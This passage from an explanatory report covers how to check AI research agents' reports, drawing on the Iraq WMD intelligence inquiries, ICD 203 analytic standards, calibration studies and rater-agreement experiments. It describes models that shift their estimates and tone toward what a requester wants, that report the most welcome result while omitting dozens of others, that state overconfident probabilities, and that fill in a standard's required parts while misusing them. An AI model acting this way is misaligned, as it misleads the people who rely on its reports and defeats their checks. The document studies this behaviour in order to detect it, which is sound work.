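Allen and Peterson measure accuracy, which they call intelligence, by how close a model's estimates for the departments come to the true effects under the neutral request. They measure stability, which they call integrity, by how much those estimates shrink when the requester wants no effect:

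Compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

If a model estimates a rise of 4 per cent under the neutral request and 1 per cent under pressure, its compliance is 0.75. By these measures, the more accurate models were generally less stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all lowered their estimates sharply when the requester wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that the ability to see several ways of analysing the data and read a request closely may also make a model more responsive to what the requester wants.

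The formula makes the comparison less reliable than it looks. It divides by the neutral estimate, so a change from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent counts as much as one from 8 to 4. An accurate model should produce estimates near zero for the three departments where nothing happened, and there trivial differences can change the ratio a lot. If a model wrongly finds almost nothing under the neutral request, its estimate also has little room to fall under pressure. The score leaves out the request to show that prices rose, although that request generally raised the stronger models' estimates.

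Other experiments don't show a simple trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 resisted the wrong guesses in Xiao and Yu's search tests, while some weaker models followed them. In the immigration study, Claude Code and Codex both used leading models but responded very differently to the same request. The hospital experiment does show that a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee stability, so a requester has to test for stability separately.

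The hospital results also seem to conflict with the immigration study, where estimates barely moved, but the two studies measured different things. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues included every estimate that the agent's code produced. In the hospital study, Allen and Peterson recorded the effect stated in the response. An agent that ran the same 50 analyses for every requester, but reported whichever result each would most welcome, would change its stated effect without changing its full set of estimates. Some of the movement in the hospital study may therefore come from which result the models reported, though Allen and Peterson also found that the request sometimes changed the methods.

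### Where to look in a report

A checker who suspects this kind of bias should start with how the agent got from its results to its conclusion. The council could require the agent to write its decision rule before it sees any results, for example that the zone worked only if admissions fell significantly more than in comparison cities in the main analysis. The checker then has to apply the rule to the results table herself, preferably before reading the agent's conclusion, because Claude Code's confirmatory runs show that having a rule in the plan isn't enough.

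She should then look for results the report omits. Alizadeh and colleagues found that when Claude Code was given the neutral request, its plans implied about 20 estimates per run, but it produced 53 on average. If the council's report presents three estimates and the trajectory contains 50, she needs to know what the other 47 were and why the agent left them out. If the report has no record of the other analyses, she can't tell a typical result from the best of 50.

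Tone needs a separate check because it can mislead even when every number is right. In Balani and Panda's test with a large sample and no effect, the request for a significant result distorted the tone of 90 per cent of the responses but made none of the conclusions wrong. A checker can replace each description with the figure behind it. For example, "encouraging early signs" might refer to a change in admissions somewhere between a fall of 8 per cent and a rise of 6 per cent.

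For an important decision, Allen and Peterson recommend asking the question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. If the estimates agree but the verdicts differ, the checker can ignore the verdicts and work from the estimates. If the estimates differ too, she has to compare the code to find which choices changed.

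## What did inquiries into intelligence failures find?

After a serious intelligence failure, a government may appoint investigators who can read the secret files and question the analysts. They trace the wrong conclusion back through the reports behind it, much as a checker traces an agent's error back through its trajectory. This section mainly covers the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US agencies' joint judgement on Iraq's weapons. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no sign that Iraq had tried to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

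Staff interviewed more than 200 people for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). In March 2005, the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission set out the evidence in its *Case Study* of Iraq. A British committee under Lord Butler examined the country's own intelligence in *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004).

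### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed its notes to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him. The foreign service would not let American officers question him and said he spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

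Nobody in the US agencies had established who he was or whether he could have seen what he described. The DIA unit that handled his reports considered itself a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, who could judge only whether the reports were plausible. They found them detailed and technically sound, but a chemical engineer can invent a story that passes this test. The analysts had some basis for rating the credibility of the information (the number in the Admiralty scheme) but almost none for rating the reliability of the source (the letter).

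There were also reasons to doubt him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

None of this reached readers of the estimate, which attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The sources other than Curveball had supplied only one report each, and the DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about that man but had not recalled his report, so analysts who came across it again had to remember the warning. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The WMD Commission found that the word apparently meant only that his account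 was technically plausible, which a lay reader would not have guessed.

Ordinary checks exposed him after the war. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed their office had begun the secret programme. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about the reported sale. Niger's former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract, but said an Iraqi delegation had come in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, a sceptical State Department analyst thought Wilson's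 findings supported the analyst's own doubts, while a CIA officer thought they partly confirmed the original reports.

The papers behind the story reached the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, a few days after the estimate appeared. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted them, but CIA analysts did not ask for copies until months later and meanwhile kept repeating the claim to officials. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies on 4 February 2003 and had identified them as forgeries by 3 March. The papers contained misspelled words, wrong official titles and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. One of the CIA's three original reports contained the same wrong weekday, so analysts could have found a reason for doubt before the papers arrived by checking the date.

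The estimate stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, but that the agencies could not confirm whether it had succeeded. The State Department's view that the claim was "highly dubious" appeared about 60 pages away, in a section on another subject. Staff had accidentally moved it there while rearranging the document.

France's assessment seemed to support the story, but the US later learned that the French had initially relied on the same forged papers. Because this was circular reporting, the French assessment should not have made the story seem any more likely to be true.

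The inquiries disagree about whether the uranium claim is supported without the forged documents. Butler's committee judged that the British government's statement that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa was well founded, because it drew on intelligence about the 1999 visit and not on the forgeries. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme told the Iraq Survey Group that the visitor had come to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. By June 2003 the CIA no longer thought it had enough other evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Proof that the documents were forged discredits the contract, but it doesn't establish whether an Iraqi official ever raised the subject of uranium.

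### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used tubes of the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness in an 81-millimetre rocket.

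All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The purchase was therefore consistent with a nuclear programme, but it was not good evidence of one, because the tubes fitted the rocket exactly. The CIA wrote that the tubes also matched a 1950s centrifuge design, but they were more than twice as long as the tubes in that design, and their walls were more than three times as thick.

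The CIA drew confidence from the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who judged that the tubes were poor material for rockets. They did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them a year earlier. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy, and a CIA analyst told the Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

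The rocket explanation had weaknesses too. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for its rockets just before the war, even though it had demanded more precise ones from abroad. The group attributed the demand for precision largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

The estimate did report the dissent about the tubes, but it said that "most agencies" saw them as compelling evidence of a nuclear programme, and so treated the agency with the most expertise as just one among many. The wording also hid that the agencies doubted each other's main reasons for concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The CIA and the DIA said that they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence and reached the same conclusion from other evidence, including the Niger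 reports, to which the other agencies gave little weight.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Layering means building a judgement on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainty forward. The Senate Intelligence Committee traces one example, the estimate's claim that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, much of it made in the past year. Analysts had seen a type of tanker truck at ammunition depots and judged that it might indicate chemical or biological weapons. They then judged from the trucks that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and from that movement that it had started making them again.

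Suppose each of these three steps was 70 per cent likely to be right if the one before it was. The chance that all three were right would be 0.7³, or 34 per cent. An analyst who treated the first two steps as facts would put that chance at 70 per cent.

US satellites photographed suspected weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. Some of the "increased activity" they saw may have appeared only because there were more pictures.

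Repetition can have the same effect. The agencies' statements about biological weapons became more certain over two years, mainly on the strength of Curveball's reports:

| Date | What the agencies told officials |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | One credible source suggests that Iraq has made biological agents, but this is unconfirmed |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
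| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

The error also spread from biological to chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little left. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the chemical section could not have known that his reports had raised the analysts' confidence.

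Some caveats disappeared in editing. The agencies were preparing a public paper at the same time as the secret estimate, and when staff made the two consistent, the summary lost phrases such as "we assess". Butler's committee found a similar fault in the British government's public dossier of September 2002, which left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The dossier also stated that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining what kind of weapons the claim was thought to refer to.

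### Assumptions that absorb the evidence

Both US inquiries found that analysts began with a reasonable assumption. They assumed that Iraq was hiding banned weapons programmes because it had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and hidden a nuclear programme that surprised the agencies in 1991. By 2002, however, analysts were treating evidence against the assumption as evidence of concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing at a suspected biological site, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience.

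Concealment weakens the evidence from a failed search but rarely removes it. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons, and that each inspection would have a 20 per cent chance of finding some sign of them if they existed. An inspection that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If ten independent inspections all find nothing, the combined ratio is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the analyst's confidence should fall to 49 per cent. If Iraq's skill at hiding things affects every site, the inspections are not independent and confidence should fall by less, but it should still fall unless the weapons were impossible to find.

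Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973. Its military intelligence service assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts therefore interpreted the Egyptian build-up at the Suez Canal as an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the Israeli government, blamed the service for persisting in this assumption, known in Israel as "the conception".

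Israeli military intelligence then set up a small devil's advocate office to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its value is uncertain. If an advocate objects to every assessment, readers learn nothing from the objection itself, and busy readers may start to ignore him. He helps only if he finds evidence or an explanation that the others missed.

The US agencies had such methods in 2002 but did not use them on the question of whether Iraq had weapons at all. A senior official told the Senate staff that outside reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus". The WMD Commission recommends contrarian teams but says they are not enough, because analysts also need to test alternatives while still weighing each piece of evidence. It also warns against contrarians who merely argue for a harder line, as a US team did with Soviet intelligence in the 1970s.

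### Did political pressure change the answer?

The Senate Committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations. The WMD Commission agreed, and reported that every analyst it asked had denied changing a judgement because of such pressure. The timing gives this some support, since the CIA first linked the tubes to centrifuges in April 2001, well before the public argument for war.

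But people may not notice a gradual influence on their own thinking, so their denials are weak evidence against it. The inquiries also had limits. The White House refused to give the Senate Committee the president's daily intelligence briefings. The Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a sentence quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, objected that readers therefore could not tell whether the agencies had needed more pushing or had been pushed too much. An earlier Carnegie report, excerpted in the think tank's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), had concluded that the sudden change in the 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

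Paul Pillar, the senior US intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, described a less direct kind of pressure in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006). In his account, the administration had already chosen war and kept asking for material to support it. Analysts spent their time on those requests and knew which answers would be welcome, so their work as a whole could become one-sided without anyone ordering a false conclusion.

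Pillar's complaint is compatible with much of what the Commission found. The Commission defined politicization as changing or skewing judgements to suit policymakers, whereas Pillar complained partly about which questions analysts had to answer. The Commission noticed that when one official asked many follow-up questions about Iraq, the replies went into the daily briefings, where other readers could take their volume as a sign of importance. It also reported that some analysts thought dissent would be unwelcome. An Energy Department analyst admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

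Foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons, which suggests that the error could have happened without pressure from Washington. But those services exchanged reports and even analysis with the US, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The available evidence can't show how different the estimate would have been if the administration had been undecided.

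### Would better methods have found the truth?

In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had advised the CIA, criticized the inquiries for examining only a failure. If analysts also rely on assumptions and explain away awkward facts when they turn out to be right, those habits don't explain why they were wrong about Iraq. An investigator would need to look at successes too to find out whether analysts do this.

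Jervis also argued that the inquiries judged the analysts with hindsight and assumed that good methods would have produced the right answer. In his view, it was reasonable to infer from Iraq's behaviour that it had weapons. Better work would have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

The inquiries had anticipated some of this. The Senate staff tried to ignore post-war discoveries until they had finished studying the earlier evidence, and they accepted in their report that careful analysis can be completely wrong. The WMD Commission doubted that closer attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the outcome. It mainly complained that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know.

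Jervis's argument is strongest for the overall conclusion. It is weaker for the tubes, because the government already had the dimensions of Iraq's rocket on file, and for the Niger papers, which outside experts exposed as forgeries within a month. Better checking would have removed both from the case, leaving a suspicion based on Iraq's past. Readers could then have decided how much to risk on that suspicion.

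### What carries over to research agents

An AI agent can make most of these mistakes. It can accept a detailed account from an unknown website, cite three pages that all go back to one document, or drop a caveat when it passes notes from one step to the next. The useful checks are also much the same. A reviewer can find out who the source is, open the original document, and compare the evidence with the rival explanation as well as the favoured one.

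Some of this is easier with agents because their work can be logged. The CIA's division chief recalled warning the deputy director that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the deputy director recalled no such conversation. A complete log would show whether one agent had passed a warning to another. The Commission also found that the US agencies had no electronic way to tell which of their papers relied on which source, so they struggled to correct them after a source was discredited. If the council keeps its agents' logs, it can search them for a withdrawn hospital study and find every report that used it. The seller would have to provide the full logs, which the commercial products that Zhan and colleagues tested did not conveniently provide.

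A checker can also repeat an agent's work under different conditions, whereas no inquiry could repeat the events of 2002 without Curveball or with an undecided president. The council could run its question 20 times with the hospital study and 20 times without it. If the agent finds that the zone worked in 18 of the runs with the study and 4 of the runs without it, the conclusion depends heavily on one source, and the report should say so. The checker can vary the request in the same way to test for the kind of influence that Pillar described. A fair comparison requires the same version of the model and saved copies of the pages, since both can change. Researchers can also meet Jervis's first objection by testing agents on questions with known answers and studying the runs that succeeded alongside those that failed.

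Dissent is harder to reproduce with AI agents. The State and Energy Departments employed different people with different knowledge, and they were right about the tubes when the majority was wrong. Yet the Commission concluded that most analysts across the agencies were "thinking the same thing". Copies of one model are likely to be even more alike than those analysts, so asking one copy to play devil's advocate may change the tone of its answers more than the knowledge behind them.

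## Can people apply a written standard to reports consistently?

In 2004, two years after the mistaken estimate on Iraq, the US Congress passed a law requiring intelligence reports to meet proper analytic standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, first set out those standards in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). ODNI issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and has since amended it slightly.

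A requester could hold an agent's report to the same standard, but this helps only if different readers reach similar verdicts. Otherwise, whether the council's report passes depends on who reads it.

### The nine standards

ICD 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. The analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards. The table shows how these apply to the council's report on its low-emission zone.

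| Standard | What it would demand of the council's report |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | State that the 12 per cent figure comes from one hospital study that nobody has repeated |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | State how likely it is that the zone caused the fall, and why the agent is unsure |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Separate "admissions fell" (information) from "hospitals recorded asthma the same way throughout" (assumption) and "the zone caused the fall" (judgement) |
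| 4. Analyse alternatives | Assess whether a mild winter caused the fall, and name evidence that would change the answer |
| 5. Be relevant and address implications | Explain what the finding means for keeping or extending the zone |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | Put the main conclusion first and acknowledge important evidence against it |
| 7. Explain changes from earlier judgements | Compare the conclusion with that of the council's last report |
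| 8. Make accurate judgements | Commit to a conclusion clear enough to prove right or wrong |
| 9. Use visual information where it helps | Chart monthly admissions before and after the zone opened |

An agent that starts each job afresh can't meet standard 7 unless the council gives it the earlier report. The directive also doesn't require analysts to document their searches, as Moore (2026) points out in *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?*, so a reader of a compliant report can't tell whether the agent looked for studies that found no effect.

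ODNI's companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a citation whenever the text names a source or a specific judgement depends on one. Analysts should cite the most original source, so the council's report should cite the hospital study and not the press release that copied its figure. If a reader who opens the source would not see why it is relevant, the text has to explain.

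Analysts may list background reading separately if they give a reason for each item, but they may not list it just to show how much they have read. This rule would exclude the long lists of uncited links that Venkit and colleagues found in agents' answers. ODNI also encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which ones conflict. The agency must keep a record of any source that can change, such as a web page, for at least a year. A record like this would let a checker compare an agent's claim with the page as the agent saw it.

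### Seven steps of probability

Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability (%) | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99 | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95 | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80 | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55 | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45 | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20 | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
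| 1–5 | Almost no chance | Remote |

Without such a table, readers assign their own numbers to the words, as the captains in Samet's study did. Even with a table, each word covers a wide range, so an agent should give a number as well as the word.

ICD 203 treats likelihood and confidence as separate statements. Likelihood is how probable an event is, such as the zone having reduced admissions, while confidence reflects the basis for that judgement, including the amount and quality of the evidence. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, an analyst can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50 per cent may still be the best estimate, but confidence should be low because a few tosses could change that estimate.

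Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the zone probably reduced admissions" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader may remember only "high confidence". A compliant version is "The zone probably reduced admissions. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one study."

Researchers who test AI agents usually take "confidence" to mean the agent's stated probability that its answer is right, which ODNI would call a likelihood.

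### Do agents know how often they are right?

Suppose a writer calls ten judgements "very likely" and six prove true. The scale implies that about eight or nine should have. The writer may have been overconfident, but with only ten judgements it could also be bad luck. A writer whose judgements each had an 80 per cent chance of being true would get six or fewer right about 12 per cent of the time. If only 60 out of 100 independent judgements proved true, bad luck would not be a plausible explanation.

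*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of browsing agents on Korean topics, describes a common way to measure the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into five groups by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group, to get the calibration error. For example, if an agent is 90 per cent sure of 60 answers and gets half of them right, the gap is 40 points. If it is 50 per cent sure of another 40 answers and gets 40 per cent right, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points.

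The table shows results from two tests. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) tested commercial products on Chinese-language questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) had models search a fixed collection of documents, and for the results shown here they all used the same keyword search. The two tests use different questions and search tools, so scores can only be compared within each test.

| Test | System | Correct answers (%) | Calibration error (points) |
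|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH, April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 42.9 | 9 |
| | Grok 3, research mode | 12.9 | 39 |
| | Perplexity, research mode | 22.6 | 53 |
| | Doubao, deep search | 26.0 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 69.0 |
| | o3 | 49.3 | 12.6 |
| | GPT-5 | 55.9 | 13.5 |

Accuracy explains some of these differences, because an agent that always states 90 per cent confidence will have a smaller error if it is right more often. It doesn't explain all of them, because OpenAI's agent was right more often than Doubao's but also seems to have stated lower confidence. If each product was overconfident in every group, the average stated confidence was about 52 per cent for OpenAI's agent and about 87 per cent for Doubao's.

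*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy at different levels of stated confidence on BrowseComp. When DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b stated 90 to 94 per cent confidence, the more accurate of the two was right 53 per cent of the time. But below 70 per cent confidence they were almost never right, and above 95 per cent they were right more than twice as often as usual. Ou and colleagues therefore had the agent retry questions when its confidence was low, and told it to avoid its earlier answers. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8 to 54.5 per cent with about four attempts per question, compared with 47.5 per cent for a majority vote over ten attempts.

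A requester can use an agent's stated confidence to decide which claims to check first, even if the numbers are too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from other agent tasks. To use the numbers as probabilities, the requester would first have to recalibrate them on questions with known answers. If the agent's "90 per cent" answers are right 55 per cent of the time, the requester should treat a stated 90 per cent as 55 per cent, at least for similar questions.

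Searching may make a model more overconfident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B on questions that it got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 88 per cent without search, 90 per cent with search and 95 per cent after training to search. But on mathematics problems, being able to run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97 to about 90 per cent. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, because code gives clear feedback and search results are noisy. The questions also differed, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the questions.

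It may help to ask an agent for the probability that its answer is correct before it writes the answer. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *DualStake* that small Qwen models were better calibrated when asked just after their last search than after they had answered. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that agents tended to distinguish likely successes from likely failures better before starting a task than when reviewing their work, though the difference was not always significant. Some agents in that study predicted success 77 per cent of the time and succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

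Xu and colleagues also trained models to state better probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average calibration error fell from 52 to 18 points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced the error further, to 15 points, but didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 54 per cent of the time after rescaling, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 71 per cent of the time after training.

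These tests use questions with short, known answers, but a report contains dozens of claims and a conclusion that may have no answer key. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, try to address this by splitting a report into smaller questions and attaching a confidence score to each claim. On a separate set of search questions, their model's calibration error was 0.34 on a normalized scale, slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36. Even accurate scores for the claims would not give the probability that the conclusion is correct. The commercial systems with calibration figures here date from 2025, so models in use in December 2026 may do better or worse.

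### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

ODNI has a 26-page rating scale for assessing reports against the nine standards. For most standards, a report gets a grade from poor (0) to excellent (3). In an experiment published in January 2019, researchers at the University of Melbourne and several other universities tested whether people using this scale agree on the grades.

The team hired 15 raters who had studied for research degrees in the humanities and had experience marking essays. The 64 reports dealt with four invented intelligence problems, and each problem came with all the necessary information. After two hours of training and practice, the raters assessed every report over four days without discussing them. The team left out standard 7 because these reports had no predecessors.

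It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. The rest comes from some raters being harsher than others or scoring inconsistently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
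| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If a single rater's reliability is r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters:

Reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.37, this predicts 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to what the team measured.

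The researchers concluded that readers should treat a single person's rating with extreme caution and that reliable quality control needs at least three raters. For the council, this means that the verdict on an agent's report depends heavily on which official gives it. The raters were new to the scale, so experienced assessors might agree more. But real problems are harder than these invented ones, which might reduce agreement, and the researchers did not know which effect would be larger.

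ODNI's procedure also uses three people, but two discuss the report and agree on an evaluation, which the third checks. The experiment averaged independent scores, so it doesn't show how consistent that procedure is. To get the benefit the team measured, the council's raters should write down their scores before they talk.

### Problems with the scale

Much of the disagreement came from the standard for visual information. When the researchers dropped that score, agreement among three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as if they had added three more raters. The reports were mostly reasoning exercises, and raters could not tell when a chart was appropriate.

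Raters also complained that the scale rewarded "box-ticking". A report could gain marks for separating facts from assumptions under headings, even if it did this badly. One rater noted that a report could score highly without answering the question. Another found that a report got a "fair" if it gave a probability with no explanation, but lost marks if it attempted an explanation and got it wrong.

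A member of the team later published a longer critique. Standard 1 covers sources, data and methods together, so a rater has to give one grade to a report that describes its sources carefully but omits its methods. Standards 4 and 6 overlap, because arguing well for one explanation requires dealing with the others. The guidance is also too brief for beginners and too restrictive for experts, who might spot the important fault without going through every item.

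Adding up the grades also lets a report with no sound logic score well. If each standard except accuracy counts for up to three points, such a report could still score 21 out of 24 with full marks for everything else. Multiplying the grades would fix this, but a report with no charts would then score zero. The critique instead recommends rules, such as requiring excellent logic and at least good grades elsewhere before a report can count as excellent. It also suggests starting from full marks and deducting points for faults, which could take much less work than confirming every strength.

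Deducting points for faults seems to suit agents' reports better than awarding points for good features. An invented source or a hidden assumption is a definite fault, but an agent can add a heading called "Alternatives considered" with almost no effort, whether or not it considered any.

### Does a compliant report prove true more often?

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong about a report, for example if all 15 reward tidy headings. The Melbourne experiment tested only consistency, and the researchers left open whether highly rated reports reach correct conclusions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had raised the same doubt about the standards in 2011.

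In a separate study, the team found that scores from the scale broadly matched its own members' assessments of the same reasoning. This is some evidence that the scale measures what experts mean by good reasoning. A high score is only weak evidence that a report is true, since a well-argued report can rest on a false document. The standard on accuracy doesn't settle whether a report is true either, because raters cannot know what will happen and in practice grade how clearly the report states a definite judgement.

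To test whether compliance predicts truth, researchers would have to rate many reports before the answers were known, then compare the high scorers with the low scorers. If 70 per cent of compliant reports and 60 per cent of the others reached the right conclusion, researchers would need about 350 reports of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Such a test could take intelligence agencies years, and many of their judgements are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. Research agents make the test much easier because they can quickly write 700 reports on questions with hidden answers. Rating the reports would take the most effort, unless researchers could trust a model judge to do it.

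### Carrying the standard over to AI

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) worked out what standards 3 and 4 would require of an AI tool. The tool would have to cite its sources so that an analyst could recreate the finding, and separate facts from descriptions of them. If a surveillance report records that a driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a street, the tool should give those details before it calls the driving "evasive". It would also have to explain why each alternative was less convincing than its main judgement.

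McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, thought AI tools might be able to do all this but reported no test of them. He proposed adding a rule to ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain it. The rule would make clear who is accountable, which is harder when an agent has done all the work and no analyst has formed a judgement.

In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for open sources that covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. But Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists how to check whether a model's report meets ICD 203 as an open research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit. The unit notes that the same input can produce different outputs. A compliance test would therefore have to cover several runs as well as several raters.

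Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, makes five recommendations:

- Mark what AI contributed to a report and describe the prompts.
- Preserve dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.
- Use several models along with human judgement.
- Train analysts to recognize AI's errors.
- Keep audit logs and review cases where AI led to mistakes.

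Disclosing the prompts would help readers most, because they could see whether the council had asked for evidence in favour of its zone. Pfaff argues that AI influences how analysts frame a problem before they write anything, and marking AI's contributions in the finished text would miss that influence. The article doesn't measure how well any of the five would work.

Moore (2026), in *The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It*, published a prompt instructing an agent to follow ICD 203 along with methods from medicine and climate science. Under the prompt's 12 rules of conduct, for example, the agent must label each assertion as fact, reported or judgement, and must keep searching after it seems to have found the answer. For any claim it checks, it must also consider at least three hypotheses and look for evidence against each one. At the end, it must reread its sources to check that it represented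 them correctly.

Moore pairs instructions with explicit prohibitions because, in his experience, instructions alone gave inconsistent results. He acknowledges that Anthropic generally advises telling its models what to do instead of what not to do. He reports no controlled trial of the prompt and had not yet used one of its features, a profile of the researcher's own biases.

The report from one of the prompt's published runs, in March 2026, followed the form of the standard but misused it. The agent checked the claim that an earlier prompt was the only published one of its kind. It rated the claim "unlikely (20–45%)", ruled out two of its three hypotheses, including the claim itself, and marked the third as supported. But it gave the third a probability of 20–45% too, when that hypothesis should have been close to certain if the other two were really ruled out. A rater who checked only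 that the required parts were present would have found the official probability scale, three hypotheses and a self-audit.

A fair trial would give the same model the same questions with and without the prompt. People who did not know which responses used the prompt would then check the answers, citations and stated probabilities. The prompt could do harm, as the ACH prompt may have done with GPT-4.

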